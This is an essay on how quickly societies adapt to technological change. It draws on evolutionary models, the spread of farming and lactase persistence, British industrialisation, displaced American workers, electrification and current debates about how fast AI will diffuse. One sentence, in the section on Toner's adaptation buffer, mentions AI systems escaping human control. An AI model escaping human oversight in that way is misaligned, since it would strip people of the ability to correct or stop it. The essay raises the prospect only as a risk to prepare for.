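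Starting point also matters in biology. In *Adaptation to a changing environment* (2022), populations facing steady change either settle at a fixed lag or fall behind without limit, depending on where they start. This result and the findings about sudden collapse come from mathematical models, so they are weaker evidence than the results from bacteria.

### Where societies differ from species

Societies, like these populations, need time to adjust, so they lag behind continuing change. But people can foresee a change, alter its speed and get better at adapting, and each of these affects the critical rate.

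If people know ten years in advance how conditions will change and adjust accordingly, a move of 40 units over 20 years produces a gap that peaks at about 15 instead of 25, which is tolerable rather than harmful. For steady change, ten years of foresight doubles the critical rate from one unit a year to two. This assumes that the forecast is right and that people act on it. They may not act even when they have an example to follow, as when accidents continued in America although legislators had the German law to copy.

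People can also raise *r*, for example by adding places on training courses. Closing 10% of the gap each year instead of 5% doubles the critical rate as well. Whether technology itself makes people adapt faster is a separate empirical question. Savings and unemployment insurance raise *L* rather than *r*. They let workers live with the gap for longer, much as a large population gives a species more time to evolve, but they don't bring workers' skills up to date.

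Governments can try to slow an economic change, as the Tudors did, whereas an animal species cannot slow a change in its climate. CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State*, an essay on Polanyi, describes the state as the place where groups fight over the pace of change. The people who choose the pace may therefore not be the ones who have to adapt. Slowing a change also has economic costs, as Law & Liberty points out, and an attempt to close one gap in the model may open another. Polanyi argued that the measures nineteenth-century societies took to protect themselves from the market disorganised industry and so endangered those societies in another way.

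An average rate of adaptation can hide the people most at risk. Suppose conditions move 0.8 units a year, and half of all workers close 10% of their gap each year while the other half close only 2%. The quicker workers settle at a gap of 8, while the slower ones head towards 40 and pass the tolerance of 20 after about 35 years. Someone who used the average rate of 6% would calculate a gap of about 13 and wrongly conclude that all workers would stay within the tolerance.

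Kopp and Matuszewski explain that weak selection can be more dangerous than moderately strong selection, because the population falls further behind its environment before selection is strong enough to make it evolve as fast as the environment changes. The political equivalent would be a change that does too little harm each year to provoke a response until people are already far behind.

The harm is harder to compare, because extinction is permanent, while a society can repair much of the damage from a transition. *Social Change*, an early review of Ogburn's theory, describes how the move from farming to industry disrupted family life until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws were in place. This recovery supports the view that societies adapt eventually, but the children who had worked in factories could not get those years back. Harm that a society can reverse may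 therefore still be permanent for the people who suffer it. In the example of 40 units over 20 years, the gap stays above the tolerance for about 11 years, which is a short time for a country but a quarter of many people's working lives.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a unit for measuring the gap between a society and its conditions. Biologists can measure a trait in standard deviations and count surviving offspring. The 5% and the 20 units in the social example are invented, and no one knows how to estimate the real values for a country. The model can show how speed, size and the ability to adjust are related, but nobody can use it to calculate the critical rate for an industrial revolution, so historians have to look for the harm directly in records of wages and health.

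## How people adapted to farming and to industrialisation

Nobody recorded the wages or illnesses of the first farmers, so the evidence of how they coped comes from bones, pottery and ancient DNA. For Britain's industrialisation there are censuses, wage records and parliamentary inquiries, and for later upheavals in the American labour market there are records of individual workers. Populations eventually recovered in all these cases, but often only after the people first affected had retired or died.

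### The slow arrival of farming

Wild wheat drops its grain when ripe, while domesticated wheat keeps it until someone threshes it. In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated that, if people harvested and resowed in the right way, plants that kept their grain could take over a field within 20 to 200 years. Later finds of ancient grain in the Near East suggest that the change took two or three thousand years. The plants could have changed much faster, so the pace probably depended on how people grew and harvested them.

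Farming then took thousands of years more to spread. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey-Smith and colleagues, 2022) traces part of that spread by following the use of milk. Herders in southwest Asia were managing sheep and goats for milk in the ninth millennium BC. Britain and Ireland had skilled dairy farmers by the fourth millennium BC, and milk use reached Finland early in the third. Milk use thus took more than 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, to spread from southwest Asia to Finland.

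Farming could also spread slowly within one region. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* dates the earliest crops in South Asia to about 8,500 years ago, at Mehrgarh in what is now Pakistan. Food production became the main way of living in the fertile north some 170 generations later, about 4,000 years ago, and took even longer to do so in the south.

In other places, farming came suddenly. The first farmers in southern Britain used a lot of milk from the start, which Evershed and colleagues attribute to experienced dairy farmers arriving from the continent. The foragers already living there may have had only a few generations to respond to a way of life that other people had developed over thousands of years.

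### Smaller bodies, larger populations

Early farmers were often shorter than the foragers before them. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some regions, however, height stayed the same or rose, and some of the more complicated cases involve a shift to growing rice in flooded fields. The decline was unusually large in South Asia, at about 9 cm for men, according to an estimate reported in *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*.

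Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured the skeletons of 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe. They found signs of impaired growth after farming arrived, followed by gradual recovery over about 6,000 years, or more than 220 generations.

The usual explanation is that farmers grew less because they ate a narrower range of foods and caught more diseases as children. But some of the change in height came from migration. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* uses DNA to predict how tall ancient Europeans would have been in similar conditions. The predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived, because the incoming farmers carried fewer of the variants that increase height. It rose again as the farmers mixed with hunter-gatherers and later with herders from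 the steppe. Akbari and colleagues found that the trend in predicted height disappears once they allow for this mixing, which suggests that natural selection had little to do with it. So part of the 6,000-year recovery in height may have come from mixing rather than from better diet and less disease in childhood.

In a 1992 paper, *The Osteological Paradox*, the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues pointed out that skeletons can also mislead about health. A child who dies quickly of an infection leaves unmarked bones, while one who survives it may carry the marks for life. A population whose skeletons show more damage could therefore have been healthier than one whose skeletons show less.

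Small bodies also went together with growing populations. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds this combination in the central Mediterranean, where women had children closer together after farming began. Their bodies may have put energy into reproduction that would otherwise have gone into growth. The farmers succeeded in evolutionary terms because they left more descendants, but in most places their bones suggest that they were not better off themselves.

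### Milk and the genes for digesting it

Milk provides the most detailed case of genetic adaptation to farming. Babies digest lactose, the main sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase, and most people stop producing much of it after early childhood. Adults who keep producing it have lactase persistence, which in Europe comes mainly from a single genetic variant.

Evershed and colleagues compared the history of milk with the history of this variant. To find out where people used milk, they gathered analyses of 6,899 traces of animal fat from pottery at 554 sites. To follow the variant, they used published DNA from more than 1,700 ancient people. The two histories are thousands of years apart:

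| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Earliest traces of milk in pottery | 7000–6000 BC |
| First known person with lactase persistence | 4700–4600 BC |
| Variant reaches an appreciable frequency | 2000 BC |

People had therefore used milk for at least 4,000 years before many of them could digest it fully as adults. The strength of selection accounts for a delay of this length. The best estimates for the whole region put the variant's advantage at between 1.1% and 1.7% per generation. On the simplest model, the number of generations it takes to rise from one frequency to another is

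generations = change in ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / advantage per generation

where *p* is the variant's frequency. With an advantage of 1.4%, going from 1% to 10% takes about 170 generations, or some 4,800 years. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* finds that the variant was common in Central Europe by the Middle Ages, and today between 71% and 80% of people in Germany and Austria carry it.

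Two findings cast doubt on the obvious explanation that the variant spread because people who could digest milk were better fed. First, it did not spread fastest where people used the most milk. The amount of milk fat in pots predicted the variant's rise no better than assuming that selection was equally strong everywhere. Second, among participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study of modern Britons, about 92% of those without lactase persistence mainly use ordinary cow's milk, and the variant makes no meaningful difference to participants' death rates or number of children.

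The researchers suggest that milk was mostly harmless to healthy people who could not digest it but dangerous to starving or sick ones, for whom diarrhoea could be fatal. They tested this by letting the strength of selection vary with how sharply the population rose and fell, a rough indicator of famine, or with how densely people settled, a rough indicator of disease. The DNA record was 689 times more probable under the famine model than under constant selection, and 284 times more probable under the disease model. Both indicators come from counts of radiocarbon dates, which are an indirect guide to how often people starved or fell ill, so the result supports the explanation but does not settle it.

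Learned habits seem to have been enough in ordinary years. Making milk into cheese or yoghurt removes much of the lactose, and some herders never developed the genetic trait for digesting lactose as adults. *Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders eat and drink a lot of dairy without the trait, and Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, describes the same puzzle on the Mongolian steppe. Gut bacteria may help, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. The same paper reports that only about a third of people today can drink milk throughout life without discomfort. Milk may also have helped farmers' bodies recover. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, link it to greater growth in the past and today.

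The learned adaptation spread with the herds, while the genetic one took thousands of years and mattered most in a crisis. Unlike learning, genetic adaptation also depended on people without the variant dying younger or raising fewer children. At a disadvantage of 1.4%, they left about 14 fewer surviving children for every thousand that carriers had. Few people at the time could have noticed the difference, but it persisted for hundreds of generations.

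Other genes were still changing long after farming arrived. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on traits connected with immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, perhaps because of new diets, larger populations or living closer to animals. Some of the changes later reversed. One variant of the gene *TYK2*, which makes people with two copies very prone to tuberculosis, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. It has since fallen to about 3%, probably because the diseases people faced had changed and a variant that helped against earlier ones had become a handicap.

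Even so, people evolved well below the maximum rate a species can sustain. The largest shift the researchers highlight, towards lighter skin, was 1.8 standard deviations of the genetic prediction in 10,000 years, or about 0.5% of a standard deviation per generation. Pagel and colleagues put the sustainable maximum at 2–4% per generation. The units differ because the first figure describes a genetic prediction and the second a trait, but the comparison is consistent with the growth of farming populations.

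These results come from Europe and the Near East. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) looked for selection in 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas and found 31 clear signals. Akbari and colleagues found 479 in a much larger sample from one region. Much less is therefore known about genetic adaptation outside Europe and the Near East.

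### Engels' pause

Britain's economy grew slowly by modern standards during the industrial revolution. According to the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, a few industries such as cotton changed quickly while most of the economy did not. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compares their figures for output per worker with the growth of real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living.

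| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wages, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Even at the fastest of these rates, output per worker took about 62 years to double. But in the first decades of the nineteenth century, the average worker gained nothing from this growth. Allen calls this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

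The average wage did not rise between 1800 and 1830, long enough for someone who started work at 15 to reach 45. Compounding the rates in the table from 1760 shows that wages did not catch up with output per worker until about 1900. Labour's share of national income followed the same path, falling from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then returning to its old level around 1900.

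Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to the time it took to build up capital. The new machines made investment very profitable, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to more than 40%. Capitalists reinvested part of these profits, and by the middle of the century they had built enough factories and equipment for wages to rise in step with productivity. If he is right, the pause lasted as long as it did because the economy needed time to adjust to the technology, and retraining workers would not have ended it much sooner.

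Other historians blame the pause on bad luck and bad policy. Poor harvests and the wars with Napoleon made food expensive early in the century, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept it expensive until 1846. American grain made food much cheaper after 1870. If these historians are right, the pause is weak evidence about the speed of technological change. Allen replies that his model reproduces both the stagnation and the recovery without these events, so they may have been incidental. This is some support for his model, but it does not show that the wars had no effect.

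The economist Gregory Clark disputes that the pause happened. He estimates that wages grew faster than the usual figures show and that output grew more slowly, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds neither estimate convincing. He also notes that British wages stagnated at a high level, because workers in Britain and the Low Countries were already the best paid in Eurasia. Great Britain's population roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851, so keeping the average wage constant was a considerable achievement. In *The Industrial Revolution* (1948), the historian T. S. Ashton pointed to Ireland, where the population also grew quickly but industry did not, and where famine and emigration removed about a fifth of the people in the 1840s.

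### City deaths and handloom weavers

Wages do not measure living conditions. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, when the national figure was around 41. Life expectancy in these cities did not clearly pass its 1820s level until the 1870s. The estimates for the earliest decades are uncertain because England only began to register all deaths in 1837.

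Evidence from heights supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud and his colleagues used military recruits' records and found that men born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s. Critics reply that recruits were not a random sample. If better jobs drew taller and healthier men away from the army, recruits would have become shorter even if the population had not. The deaths in the cities are harder to dismiss, and many of the dead were small children, who had no chance to adapt.

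Handloom weavers are the best-known workers whom industrialisation displaced. They wove cotton at home, and their weekly earnings fell from more than 20 shillings in the early years of the nineteenth century to about 6 by the 1830s. Prices also fell, so their buying power dropped by less, but still severely. The usual estimates, which go back to the statistician George Henry Wood, put the number of weavers at about 184,000 in 1806, 240,000 in 1830, 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850.

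Handloom weavers' pay was already falling before power looms were common. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but Britain had only a few thousand in use by 1813. Pay was falling by then because plain weaving was easy to learn and new people kept taking it up. A young person who became a handloom weaver in 1820 was entering a declining trade.

Handloom weaving declined too fast after 1830 for retirement alone to account for the fall. With careers of 48 years, retirement removes only about 2.1% of an occupation's original workforce each year. Handloom weaving lost 82% of its workers in 20 years, or 4.1% a year, so about half of the workers it lost must have left in mid-career or died early. Many weavers' children went into the factories, while older weavers often stayed at the loom as their pay fell.

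### From recognised harm to law

Parliament passed laws against many of the harms of industrialisation, usually long after people had recognised them. The table counts a harm as recognised from the date of an early public investigation or protest, and distinguishes the first law from the first effective one.

| Problem | Recognised | First law | Law with real force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's work in mills | 1784, when Manchester doctors reported on a fever at a cotton mill | 1802 (18 years) | 1833, with paid inspectors (49 years) |
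| Disease in crowded towns | 1796, when Manchester doctors set up a board of health | 1848 (52 years) | 1875, with duties on every district (79 years) |
| Children without schooling | 1816, when a parliamentary committee investigated London | 1870 (54 years) | 1880, with compulsory attendance (64 years) |
| Industrial workers without a vote | 1819, when cavalry attacked a reform meeting in Manchester | 1832, mainly for the middle class (13 years) | 1867, for many working men in towns (48 years) |

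The average lag before a law with real force was 60 years, a little over two generations. That is within the 45 to 65 years that Ogburn estimated for American compensation laws. A child who was eight and working in a cotton mill in 1784 would have been 57 when the first inspectors arrived.

The lags depend heavily on the starting dates. Counting from Edwin Chadwick's 1842 report on sanitation, for example, cuts the lag for public health from 79 years to 33. Some of the delay also arose because doctors in the 1840s blamed disease on bad air and did not know about germs.

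Parliament could act much faster when it wanted to. In May 1842 a royal commission published an account, with drawings, of women and small children hauling coal underground. By August Parliament had banned women, girls and boys under ten from working there. So the 60-year average describes how long reformers took to win and is a poor estimate of how quickly a legislature can respond. The people who suffered most had no vote for most of the period, but the laws of 1833 and 1842 protected some of them before they could vote.

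### Who adjusts when a job disappears

Averages for wages and health cannot show whether individual workers recovered. Researchers can now follow the same people from one census to the next and separate those who held a job when it disappeared from those who came after them.

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by hand until AT&T replaced them, city by city, with machines that responded to a dial. Similar places often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to study more than 2,800 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Women often changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees compiled by members of the public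 to find the same women in later censuses.

After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in cities that had not switched. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and the typical pay in their new occupations was about 5% lower.

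The next generation did much better. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were just as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, because more of them became typists, secretaries or waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The researchers also found no sign that wages settled at a much lower level, though their data on pay are limited.

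The replacement of manual switchboards was sudden, but it removed only about 2% of young women's jobs in each city, and operators usually left the job soon anyway. In cities that kept manual switchboards, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later; among those over 25, about 40% were. AT&T could have shed most of its operators over a decade by not replacing those who left. For this occupation, the speed of change is better measured against the time people normally stayed in the job than against a whole working life.

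Competition from imports can displace workers much as machines do. Chinese exports to the United States grew very quickly in the 1990s and especially after 2001. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 American local labour markets by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. To exclude changes that began in America, they used China's exports to other rich countries to estimate how much competition each industry faced. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

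In a 2016 review, the same three researchers found that wages and employment in the affected places stayed low for at least a decade, although economists had expected displaced workers to move to other industries or places. *Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, follows both the places and the workers up to 2019. Total employment in the affected places more than recovered after 2010. But most of the new workers had been too young to work when the imports arrived, or were immigrants taking their first American job, and they worked mainly in services such as health care and retail. Few former factory workers moved into these jobs, and those who had been employed when the imports arrived had still not fully recovered their lost earnings by 2019.

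Older workers moved into American factory occupations after 1900 but not into computer-heavy ones after 1980. Adão and colleagues modelled both episodes to estimate how much less valuable a new technology is when workers adjust slowly, since the gains then come later and go mostly to future generations. In the version for computers, older workers do not respond to higher pay at all. If they responded strongly enough for a 1% rise in relative pay to draw in 3% more labour, the loss from slow adjustment would be a third smaller.

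| Change | People already working | New entrants |
|---|---|---|
| British handloom weaving, 1806–1850 | Long fall in pay, then many left or died early | Kept joining at first, then went to factories |
| American manufacturing after 1900 | Moved into the growing occupations | Moved in at a similar rate |
| Telephone switching, 1920–1940 | Older operators often stopped working | Found other jobs at the usual rate |
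| Computers after 1980 | Did not move into the growing occupations | Supplied all the growth |
| Chinese imports after 1990 | Rarely changed industry or regained lost earnings | Supplied most of the recovery |

New cohorts of workers did most of the adjusting in the last three cases. It therefore makes sense to measure the speed of a change against the length of a working life when the change demands very different skills or affects people who have spent many years in one trade. A working life is too long a period for a change like the one after 1900, when workers could use much of what they already knew. The case of the operators suggests that it can also be too long for the economy as a whole, since the young found other work within a few years, even though many older women did not.

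New entrants may not do well either. Feigenbaum and Gross found that fewer new jobs replaced the lost ones both in towns that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) argue that people learn to do senior work by first doing junior work, so automating junior tasks may leave the next generation without a way to learn. The economy could then no longer rely on young people to adapt.

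### Recovery by replacement

Whether people adapted to these transitions depends on whether "people" means a population or the individuals in it. By 1900 British workers earned more than twice as much as in 1780 and lived longer, and their children went to school. It is fair to say that the society adapted, and that most of its members ended up far better off than they would have been without industry. But many of the weavers never recovered, and the sewers of the 1870s came too late for the children who died in Manchester in the 1830s. These losses count as the lasting harm that the argument about speed requires, even though the society overcame them.

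It is less clear how much of the harm came from speed. Farming took more than a hundred generations to develop and spread, yet farmers' health still suffered in many places. A transition twice as slow would hardly have helped someone who grew up on a poor diet among infected animals, because the harm came from the new conditions. Genetic adaptation might have kept up better, but only if the change had taken tens of thousands of years. Some people adapted faster by other means, such as learning to ferment milk.

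Speed mattered much more for the telephone operators. Most of them would have left within ten years anyway, and the young women who came after them found other work, so a gradual changeover would probably have prevented most of the losses. Handloom weavers were an intermediate case. If the power loom had spread more slowly, more of them could have retired from the trade, but their pay had begun to fall before the machines were common, and it would have kept falling as long as new weavers kept joining.

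## Whether adaptation speeds up with technology

Those who fear that AI will leave people further behind than earlier technology left handloom weavers and telephone operators assume that people will adapt at much the same pace while technology speeds up. Some writers reply that technology can't change people's lives faster than people adopt it. Others expect new technology to help people adapt faster. Both replies have to account for the steps in adaptation, such as raising a child or holding an election, that take about as long as they ever did.

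### Technology spreads at the speed of its users

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed the view of AI as a "normal" technology in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the essay, AI methods, applications and adoption each move on a different timescale, and human speed has limited the spread of every general-purpose technology for two centuries. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

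| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Products must work reliably as well as impressively |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps | People have to learn how to use the product |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

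Slow adoption would also slow invention if Narayanan is right that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades.

A company can now offer a new system to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how much people use the system and what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

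Jason Crawford's essay *Big tech transitions are slow* makes a similar case from older examples. When Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712, an observer could have correctly predicted that engines would one day replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

If this view is right, there is a natural limit to how far people can fall behind their conditions, because conditions change only when people adopt something new. The strength of that limit depends on why adoption was slow in the past.

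### Forty years to electrify a factory

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes several drawbacks of this system: the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, a single breakdown could stop a whole room, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

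Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor, which let managers place machines wherever the work required. Factories widely adopted this last arrangement in the 1920s.

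The economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had raised productivity so little by the late 1980s. David (1989) remarks that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories around 1900, and David (1990) estimates that they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine's figures show that electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78% of the drive in 1929.

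Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards, and Devine's index implies 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had halved between 1879 and 1919, rose by half between 1919 and 1929. Electricity explains only part of these gains, because the assembly line spread in the same years, though factories with separately powered machines were easier to arrange as assembly lines.

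David, as quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, said the delay occurred because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. If factories last 40 years and owners electrify only when rebuilding, one factory in 40 switches each year, and the electrified share takes 18 years to rise from 5% to half, close to David's two decades. The 40-year life is an assumption, but the calculation shows that durable buildings could have caused most of the delay even if managers had understood electricity perfectly.

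This weakens the comparison with AI, because a firm can start using new software without a new building. But firms also have old procedures, contracts and regulators, which can outlast a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

### AI that does not wait for its users

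Even slow adoption can happen faster than people can adapt, because the people who adopt a technology are often not the people who have to cope with it. AT&T chose when each city would switch to dial telephones, and the operators had to find other work. An attacker can use AI to break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital has not adopted AI. A firm may also adopt AI before it has worked out how to manage it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) describes an adaptation-speed problem in which AI enters people's work faster than organisations can change how they arrange and govern that work.

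AI agents might also remove a delay that slowed earlier technologies, when people had to reorganise work themselves, as they did when they redesigned factories around electric motors. An AI agent could study how a firm works, reorganise the tasks and do most of them itself, so few employees would have to learn anything. New firms built around such agents would have no existing systems to replace, and could take customers from established firms that were still reorganising. Competition would then determine how quickly firms had to adapt.

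Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving the system can't remove them. They apply this even to AI that improves its own design, though they concede they are more likely to be wrong if anyone builds such AI. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly mock the expectation that artificial general intelligence will simply dissolve human institutions.

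Their answer is strongest where the law requires a person to take responsibility. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously read scans better within five years. Narayanan reports that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to depend on radiologists being better than AI at anything. But radiologists have mostly used AI as a tool, so the example is weak evidence about systems that run a whole process in a trade with no such legal requirement.

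Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that diffusion now feels dramatically faster to the people using the technology. In the 1990s, computers and internet access were expensive at first, so many people tried the internet at work or at a friend's house years before they had it at home, and they had time to learn while prices fell. New AI abilities now reach everyone at once, and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion itself only slightly faster.

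New firms are a good test of whether people and laws limit how fast AI spreads, because they have no old equipment or habits to replace. If they still take many years to make full use of AI, those limits remain. If they displace established competitors within two or three years, the limits have weakened, and electrification is a poor guide to AI.

### Tools for adapting faster

Other writers accept that AI could spread quickly but expect it to speed up adaptation too. The fullest account comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation narrowly, as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which abilities developers create or how those abilities spread. For example, criminals might use AI to write convincing personal emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can respond at three points:

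- It can avoid the attack by making staff names and contact details harder to find.
- It can defend itself by training staff and installing software that flags suspicious messages.
- It can limit the damage afterwards, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones.

To adapt to every new danger, a society has to repeat a cycle of identifying the risk, finding and comparing possible responses, putting the best ones into practice, and checking whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it is good at completing this cycle.

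AI could clearly shorten the first two steps. It can search for dangerous flaws, monitor for early signs of harm and help researchers invent countermeasures, as engineers did with the airbag. Some defences could act without waiting for a person. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes systems that learn what normal activity looks like and contain a threat before anyone knows about it.

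Putting a response into practice is harder to speed up. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and England banned it in workplaces in 2007. Faster research would have shortened that 57-year gap very little. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that AI may create problems faster than societies are equipped to solve them, and that some of the damage could be irreversible.

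### The interval before a capability spreads

Defenders have a head start if the most advanced AI reaches them before everyone else. Training a system as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, according to estimates cited by Bernardi and colleagues, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six.

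The AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds a strategy on this pattern. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments can't keep a dangerous ability out of circulation indefinitely, because more and more people can afford it. They can use the time before it spreads, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer:

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when people can clearly foresee the ability

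Under the formula, the buffer grows if developers delay wide availability, for example by keeping their newest models private for a while, or if researchers get better at forecasting what AI will soon be able to do. Toner suggests several ways to use the time, many of which don't require AI: preparing the companies that run power grids and other infrastructure, building new AI abilities into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

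Suppose hospitals need three years to replace vulnerable computer systems, but only two years pass between a clear warning and widespread access to AI that can break into them. The hospitals would finish a year late. Getting the warning six months earlier and delaying the AI's release by six months would close the gap. But if AI progressed three times as fast, the two years would shrink to eight months, and even with an extra year the hospitals would finish 16 months late.

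Toner acknowledges this weakness and is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. The buffer could also disappear if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much more dangerous. She does not expect the strategy to help much against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

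Researchers can partly measure whether technology speeds up adaptation. In computer security, they could record how long most computers take to receive a repair after someone discovers a flaw, and compare this with how long attackers take to exploit it. If the repair time falls at least as fast as the attack time, new tools are helping defenders keep up. A similar measure for society as a whole is harder to build. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the outcome that matters and the capacities thought to produce it before designing a measurement.

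### A century of progress in a decade

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) think adaptation will fall behind even with AI's help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would come less than eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

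As in the objection to economic time, the danger is that people keep their old pace as technology speeds up. For them, a tenfold acceleration would be like living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can do the work of human researchers, roughly a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, given that ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. They raise this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, total research effort still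 grows ten million-fold.

That leaves a thousandfold margin, but it matters little if progress has to wait for physical experiments. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however much thinking goes into its design. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly while medicine lags. They also expect AI to design better experiments and to replace some experiments with simulations.

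Some parts of adaptation seem as hard to speed up as a drug trial. A child who started school at five when the accelerated decade began would still be in school when it ended. Americans would hold two or three presidential elections in that decade, compared with 25 in an ordinary century. Trust also takes time, because running a thousand copies of an AI system for a day can produce a thousand days of experience but can't show whether the system still behaves well after five years of use.

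### The arithmetic of slow steps

Suppose adapting to a new technology takes ten years. Nine of them go on research, planning and training, which AI could make ten times faster. The remaining year goes on an election or a trial that AI can't shorten. The whole process then takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years, which is only about 5.3 times faster. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work keeps its old speed and the rest goes *s* times faster,

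overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share of the work at its old speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Most that is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

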